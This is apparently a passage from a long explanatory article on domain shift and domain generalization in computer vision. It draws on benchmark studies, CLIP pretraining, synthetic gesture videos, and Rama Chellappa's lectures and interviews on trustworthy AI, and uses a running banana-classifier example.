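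The banana dealer's warm lamps are such a case. Suppose the dealer trains on equal amounts of labelled fruit from the warehouse and the lamp-lit shop. Readings of 6 to 10 make up half the fruit in each place, but they mean good fruit in the warehouse and green fruit in the shop. A classifier given only the reading must get half of these wrong, which is 25% of all the fruit. A classifier also given the location can get everything right. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap between the two error rates is at most the probability that the best classifiers of each kind disagree, and at least that probability weighted by the certainty of the location-aware classifier's predictions. Here those predictions are always certain, so both limits equal 25%. MetaReg could not close this gap, because it also produces a single classifier that receives no information about the domain.

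In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a study like DomainBed for models that combine signals such as video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks and describe the gains of eight specialised methods over plain training as marginal, but some of the gains they report are larger than that. With video and sound from unfamiliar kitchens, the best method recognises 64.9% of actions, against 59.8% for plain training. In diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, the best method reaches 78.2%, against 69.9% for plain training and 99.9% for models trained on the target conditions. However, MBCD, the best method on the kitchen data, comes last on the motor data, behind plain training, so a developer would struggle to pick the right method beforehand.

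### The effect of large-scale pre-training

DomainBed's models started from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs. Many newer methods start from CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, compared such methods on five of DomainBed's datasets, using an open version of CLIP. Before further training, they also scored how well each image matched the text of its correct label, and they separated the poorly matched images from the rest.

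| Model | PACS (%) | Wildlife cameras (%) | Average, five datasets (%) | Average, poorly matched images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 97.0 | 33.2 | 71.5 | 48.1 |
| Plain training from CLIP | 85.2 | 39.0 | 65.5 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 96.8 | 58.5 | 78.1 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the target as well | 97.2 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 75.8 |

On PACS, plain training lowers CLIP's original accuracy by 12 points. CLIPood avoids this by keeping the weights and outputs close to those of the original model, and its average is 12.6 points above plain training. DomainBed's one-point rule therefore does not extend to models that start from CLIP. The gains now come mostly from preserving what the model has already learned. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel of an image, describes the same change, from extracting general features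 from the source data to preserving those of a pre-trained model.

The poorly matched images are hard for CLIP almost by definition, but a model also trained on the target domains gets 75.8% of them right. CLIPood beats plain training by 10 points on these images but is still nearly 19 points short of that model. That gap is even larger on the wildlife camera images.

*SHED* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for CoOp, a method that tunes CLIP's text prompts on the source domains. On PACS, CoOp does worse than untuned CLIP. On the wildlife cameras, it raises average accuracy from 33.4% to 47.0% but lowers accuracy by about ten points at one of the four locations.

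CLIP's score on PACS may not measure domain generalization, because CLIP was trained on web images, which include many drawings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and used it to filter a web collection of about 200 million images, at least 7.9% of which were renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

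A model trained only on natural images classified 17.8% of the renditions correctly, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on a random sample of the web collection. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised the first model's score to 40.8%, while its accuracy on natural images fell by less than a percentage point. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles thus comes from training on those styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that domain generalization remains unsolved even with very large datasets. They did find that natural images help somewhat, because a model trained on more of them needs far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

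## Domain shift and trust in deployed systems

Outside his technical papers, Chellappa treats domain shift as one of several reasons people might hesitate to trust a deployed AI system. In December 2018 he chaired a National Academies workshop on machine learning that withstands attacks and anomalies. According to the University of Maryland's *Chellappa Chairs National Academy Workshop on Machine Learning* (2019), his talk presented generative adversarial networks, the kind of image generator used in Generate to Adapt, as a tool against both domain shift and deliberate attacks. In a table of the speakers' research priorities published by the National Academies, Chellappa's included networks that keep changing their configuration, common-sense reasoning, and cooperation between people and machines. Judy Hoffman of Georgia Tech asked for effective measures of a model's uncertainty.

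### Cases from the 2021 lecture

Chellappa was blunter in his 2021 lecture. According to one slide, deep learning "tightly clings to training data and does not generalize well", and no performance measure shows why and when it works. Near the end he wrote, "If AI does not adapt, it is not learning." His group's methods do not meet that standard if taken literally. UNITE and Generate to Adapt adjust a model once, to a target domain chosen in advance, and MetaReg does not adjust it to the target.

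One case in the lecture is vehicle detection on low-resolution traffic cameras. Their footage, which the slides call CATT, was unlabeled, but an existing traffic dataset, UA-DETRAC, had labels. Chellappa's team used a cycle-consistent generative network to make UA-DETRAC images look like CATT footage. Such a network learns to translate images from one domain to the other and back, with a penalty if the round trip changes the image, and it needs no matching pairs of images. The team trained vehicle detectors on the translated images with the original labels, then ran the detectors on the real footage. The labels stay correct only if the translation leaves every vehicle in place. The method degrades the clean images instead of repairing the poor ones, which makes sense because no translation can recover detail that a camera never captured.

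The lecture's results on activity detection show the effect of unfamiliar surroundings more clearly. The systems had to find 37 kinds of activity in long surveillance videos. When they were set to raise false alarms 2% of the time, the lowest miss rates were 34% at known facilities and about 54% at unknown ones. With infrared video from known facilities, the miss rate was 68%. Because the facilities differed, some of the gap between known and unknown ones may come from harder scenes.

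Face recognition did much better. Chellappa reports that, on photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, systems accepted over 90% of genuine matches with a false match rate of one in ten million. That accuracy may not hold for other images in his slides, which include faces photographed at 300, 650 and 1,000 metres, and a dataset whose source images are in visible light and whose target images come from four short-wave infrared cameras.

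The pathology network in Hien Nguyen's slide was DenseNet-121, a standard model, and the images showed glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. Chellappa has discussed this kind of failure again in later interviews.

### A qualified yes

In 2022 Chellappa published *Can We Trust AI?*, a book for general readers written with the journalist Eric Niiler. Days later, in the Singularity Radio interview *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, he answered the title question with a qualified yes. He said he wrote the book partly because people ask whether AI will work everywhere and whether it makes wrong decisions about some groups.

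Chellappa argued that developers should declare a system's limits in advance, much as drug makers list the patients who should not take a drug. His example was a vehicle detector that comes with a warning not to use it in rain. He also argued that a product required to work everywhere would be too simple to deliver the full benefits, and he asked how anyone would define "everywhere". A self-driving car that works in Phoenix may not work in Hong Kong or London. Declaring limits is a more modest aim than domain generalization, but the two are compatible, since developers can declare limits while the research problem remains open.

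Chellappa also wants people to make the final decisions. Ball-tracking technology can overrule the umpire in cricket, but he said he would not let technology overrule people in fields such as medicine, where experience counts.

Chellappa thinks critics hold AI to a stricter standard than people. Thousands die in ordinary car accidents every year, but an autonomous car that hits a lamp post causes an outcry. An algorithm also gives the same output for the same input, whereas a person's decision can depend on mood, so developers can probe the algorithm for weaknesses and fix them. This consistency is an advantage when developers know what to probe for, but it helps less under domain shift, because slides from a new laboratory are different inputs, and a consistent model may repeat its mistake on every one.

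In January 2023, on the podcast AI: Decodes the System, Chellappa compared AI to a sometimes troublesome best friend that people have to watch and refine. Answering questions on Reddit that summer as ramaling, he quoted Ronald Reagan's motto "Trust but Verify" and called for constant monitoring of AI systems. He mentioned style transfer, which changes the look of an image but keeps its content, as a technique being developed to handle differences between pathology laboratories. Asked about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, he said he was not qualified to comment. His case for trust is therefore about whether a system performs its task correctly and fairly. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) go further and analyse the concepts and methods shared by research on distribution shift and AI safety.

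### Shift, attack and bias

In *Trustworthy AI Systems for Computer Vision and Medicine*, a March 2025 talk for the University of Arizona, Chellappa named domain shift, adversarial attacks and bias as three weaknesses of AI systems.

Domain shift can happen without anyone intending it, as when a camera ages or a hospital changes its reagents, and it changes most of the images in a similar way. In an adversarial attack, someone alters the input on purpose to cause an error. The 2021 slides describe patch attacks, in which the attacker can change pixels at will but only within a small region. A patch can also cause errors outside that region, because object detectors use an object's surroundings to recognise it. Bias, in the sense Chellappa uses for face recognition, is a difference in performance between groups of people, and it can occur even if nothing changes between training and use. If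 95% of the faces in both training and use belong to one group, a network can be 95% accurate overall while getting every other face wrong.

Adversarial patches and blurred images also need different remedies. Segment and Complete, the patch defence in Chellappa's slides, finds the patch and removes it. This would not help with a blurred traffic camera, where the whole image has changed. A detector adapted to the blurred camera would still be vulnerable to an attacker who searches for its remaining errors.

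Work on bias shares a technique with domain adaptation. PASS, a method by Dhar and colleagues in Chellappa's group, trains a second network to predict gender or skin tone from face features, and trains the features so that this prediction fails. Adversarial adaptation does the same with a network that predicts which domain the features came from. According to the slides, PASS reduces bias but also lowers face verification accuracy, and D&D++, another of the group's methods, loses less accuracy. The same errors can also count as both domain shift and bias, as when developers train a system mostly on light-skinned faces and deploy it where most people have darker skin.

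Chellappa continued these themes in the abstract of a winter-school lecture on biometrics (2025), adding privacy and explainability and describing work on recognising people by face, body and gait at different ranges and altitudes. The school's programme for the following year includes his lecture *Defending Biometrics Systems* (2026). According to IEEE's announcement of a 2027 conference talk, *Trustworthy AI for Computer Vision and Medicine*, his recent work has increasingly focused on trustworthy AI.

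### Synthetic data for unrecorded conditions

One of the closing points of the 2021 lecture is "Synthetic AI – AI via imagination", followed by a line from William Blake: "What is now proved was once only imagined." The reasoning is that sensors record only what has happened in front of them, while a simulator can also render what has not, with correct labels. A simulator could therefore fill a gap that adaptation leaves open, for example by supplying the brown bananas missing from the dealer's training photographs. However, the rendered bananas would differ from real ones in other ways, which would replace the original domain shift with a new one.

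*Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Action Recognition* (2023) introduced RoCoG-v2, a dataset that allows a test of this exchange. Arun Reddy and Ketul Shah contributed equally to the paper, and Chellappa is the last of its nine authors, who also include Hoffman. The dataset covers seven arm signals from a US Army field manual, such as "halt" and "follow me", that could direct a robot. Ten people performed them for a drone camera, either on the ground ten metres away or in the air fifteen metres away at an angle of 45°, which produced 482 real videos. A simulator built on a game engine produced about 107,000 synthetic videos that systematically varied terrain, lighting, camera angle, body build and skin colour.

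Reddy and colleagues trained two video networks, I3D and X3D, starting both from weights trained on real Kinetics-400 videos. They compared the source-only baseline with two adaptation methods, DANN and CO²A. CO²A guesses labels for target videos and trains the network to represent clips with the same label similarly across domains. The 191 test videos show four people who do not appear in the training videos. Each table cell gives the accuracy of I3D and then of X3D, averaged over three runs.

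| Source → target | Source-only (%) | DANN (%) | CO²A (%) | Trained on target labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ground → real ground | 80.3 / 75.3 | 69.7 / 79.0 | 70.3 / 74.0 | 83.0 / 87.0 |
| Synthetic air → real air | 48.0 / 34.5 | 45.4 / 61.2 | 60.4 / 63.0 | 68.1 / 70.3 |
| Real ground → real air | 52.4 / 54.2 | 53.5 / 49.8 | 56.4 / 56.4 | 68.1 / 70.3 |
| Synthetic ground → real air | 41.1 / 34.1 | 41.4 / 64.8 | 45.1 / 32.4 | 68.1 / 70.3 |

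On videos filmed from the ground, I3D trained only on synthetic videos scores within three points of a model trained on real ones, though it uses 44,510 synthetic videos compared with 204 real ones. Domain adaptation then lowers I3D's score by about ten points.

The aerial results bear more directly on Chellappa's argument. Suppose a developer has real videos from the ground and needs a model that works from the air. Without adaptation, training on rendered aerial videos gives 48.0% and 34.5%, which is worse than training on the real ground videos. With CO²A, the rendered aerial videos do better than the ground videos, by 4.0 points with I3D and 6.6 with X3D. But CO²A needs real aerial videos, even if they are unlabelled, so in this test synthetic data could replace some of the labelling but not the filming. The developer's most natural choice would be to train on the real ground videos and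 the rendered aerial ones together. Reddy and colleagues did not try this, though they cite earlier work in which mixing real and synthetic data helped.

The results are also erratic. Six of the sixteen adapted scores fall below their source-only baselines. In the hardest setting, with X3D, DANN nearly doubles the accuracy while CO²A slightly lowers it. The standard deviation between runs reaches 9.6 points, and Reddy and colleagues attribute the large variation to the small test sets.

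Chellappa's group then asked whether large pre-trained models could work without adaptation. *An evaluation of large pre-trained models for gesture recognition using synthetic videos* (Reddy, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the networks without further training. Each network turns the videos into features, and each real test video receives the majority label of its three nearest neighbours in a training set of either about 44,000 synthetic ground videos or 203 real ones.

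| Video model | Synthetic neighbours (%) | Real neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViCLIP, trained on videos with text | 19.2 | 40.4 |
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on Kinetics | 32.3 | 60.6 |
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on Something-Something | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| Larger VideoMAE, fine-tuned on Something-Something | 64.6 | 71.7 |

All nine models did better with the real videos, and Reddy and colleagues describe the gap as "still far from solved". Something-Something probably helps because its classes, like gestures, depend on motion, while many Kinetics classes can be recognised from objects and scenery. When the gestures were described to ViCLIP in words, its accuracy was at most 26.3%, compared with 14.3% for guessing among seven classes.

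The larger VideoMAE cuts the gap from 25 points to 7, so using a larger model may solve much of the problem, though this is a single comparison on about a hundred videos. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that video networks become less robust to the synthetic-to-real shift the more they train on real videos. The evidence for this is weaker because the extra fine-tuning used Kinetics collections already in the earlier training data, so it may have narrowed the models' features without adding much new data.

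The real videos had an advantage in both studies because they came from the same type of drone and the same two places as the test videos. A developer preparing for a condition that has never been filmed would have no such videos, so even a mediocre synthetic set could be useful.

### From accuracy to trust

Even when a method raises a model's average accuracy on a new domain, that average does not show which mistakes remain. In all four RoCoG-v2 settings, the networks commonly confused "move forward" with "move in reverse", a serious error when the gestures control a robot.

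Chellappa's safeguards depend on someone noticing that conditions have changed. A driver can see rain and switch off the detector, but a difference in reagents is harder to notice, and the developer can only declare limits that somebody has thought to test. Chellappa concedes that nobody can cover everything that might go wrong, and wants a way to catch failures quickly and fix them. If a person is to make the final decision, the model should also flag doubtful answers. In his 2021 lecture, Chellappa listed rigorous estimates of a network's uncertainty among the goals of a research project on the mathematics of deep learning. The wider problem remains open. In *Shift Happens*, the description of a 2026 workshop, Ni and Goyal write that models combining images and text often fail unpredictably in deployment, and ask whether developers can predict such failures.

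A model's confidence can be misleading. The banana classifier accepts every reading above 5.5. If it measures confidence by distance from that cut-off, it is most confident about a reading of 15. In the shop with older fruit, that reading means a brown banana, which the classifier should reject.

A separate check could flag any reading above 10, because the training photographs included none. This works well with the older fruit, where the check catches all the brown bananas at 13 to 15 and raises two false alarms, at 11 and 12. It fails completely under the warm lamps, where good fruit reads 11 to 15 and green fruit reads 6 to 10. The classifier accepts both, wrongly in the case of the green fruit, but the check flags only the good fruit because the green fruit's readings fall within the training range. The dealer would have to cut open a few of the accepted bananas to discover this.
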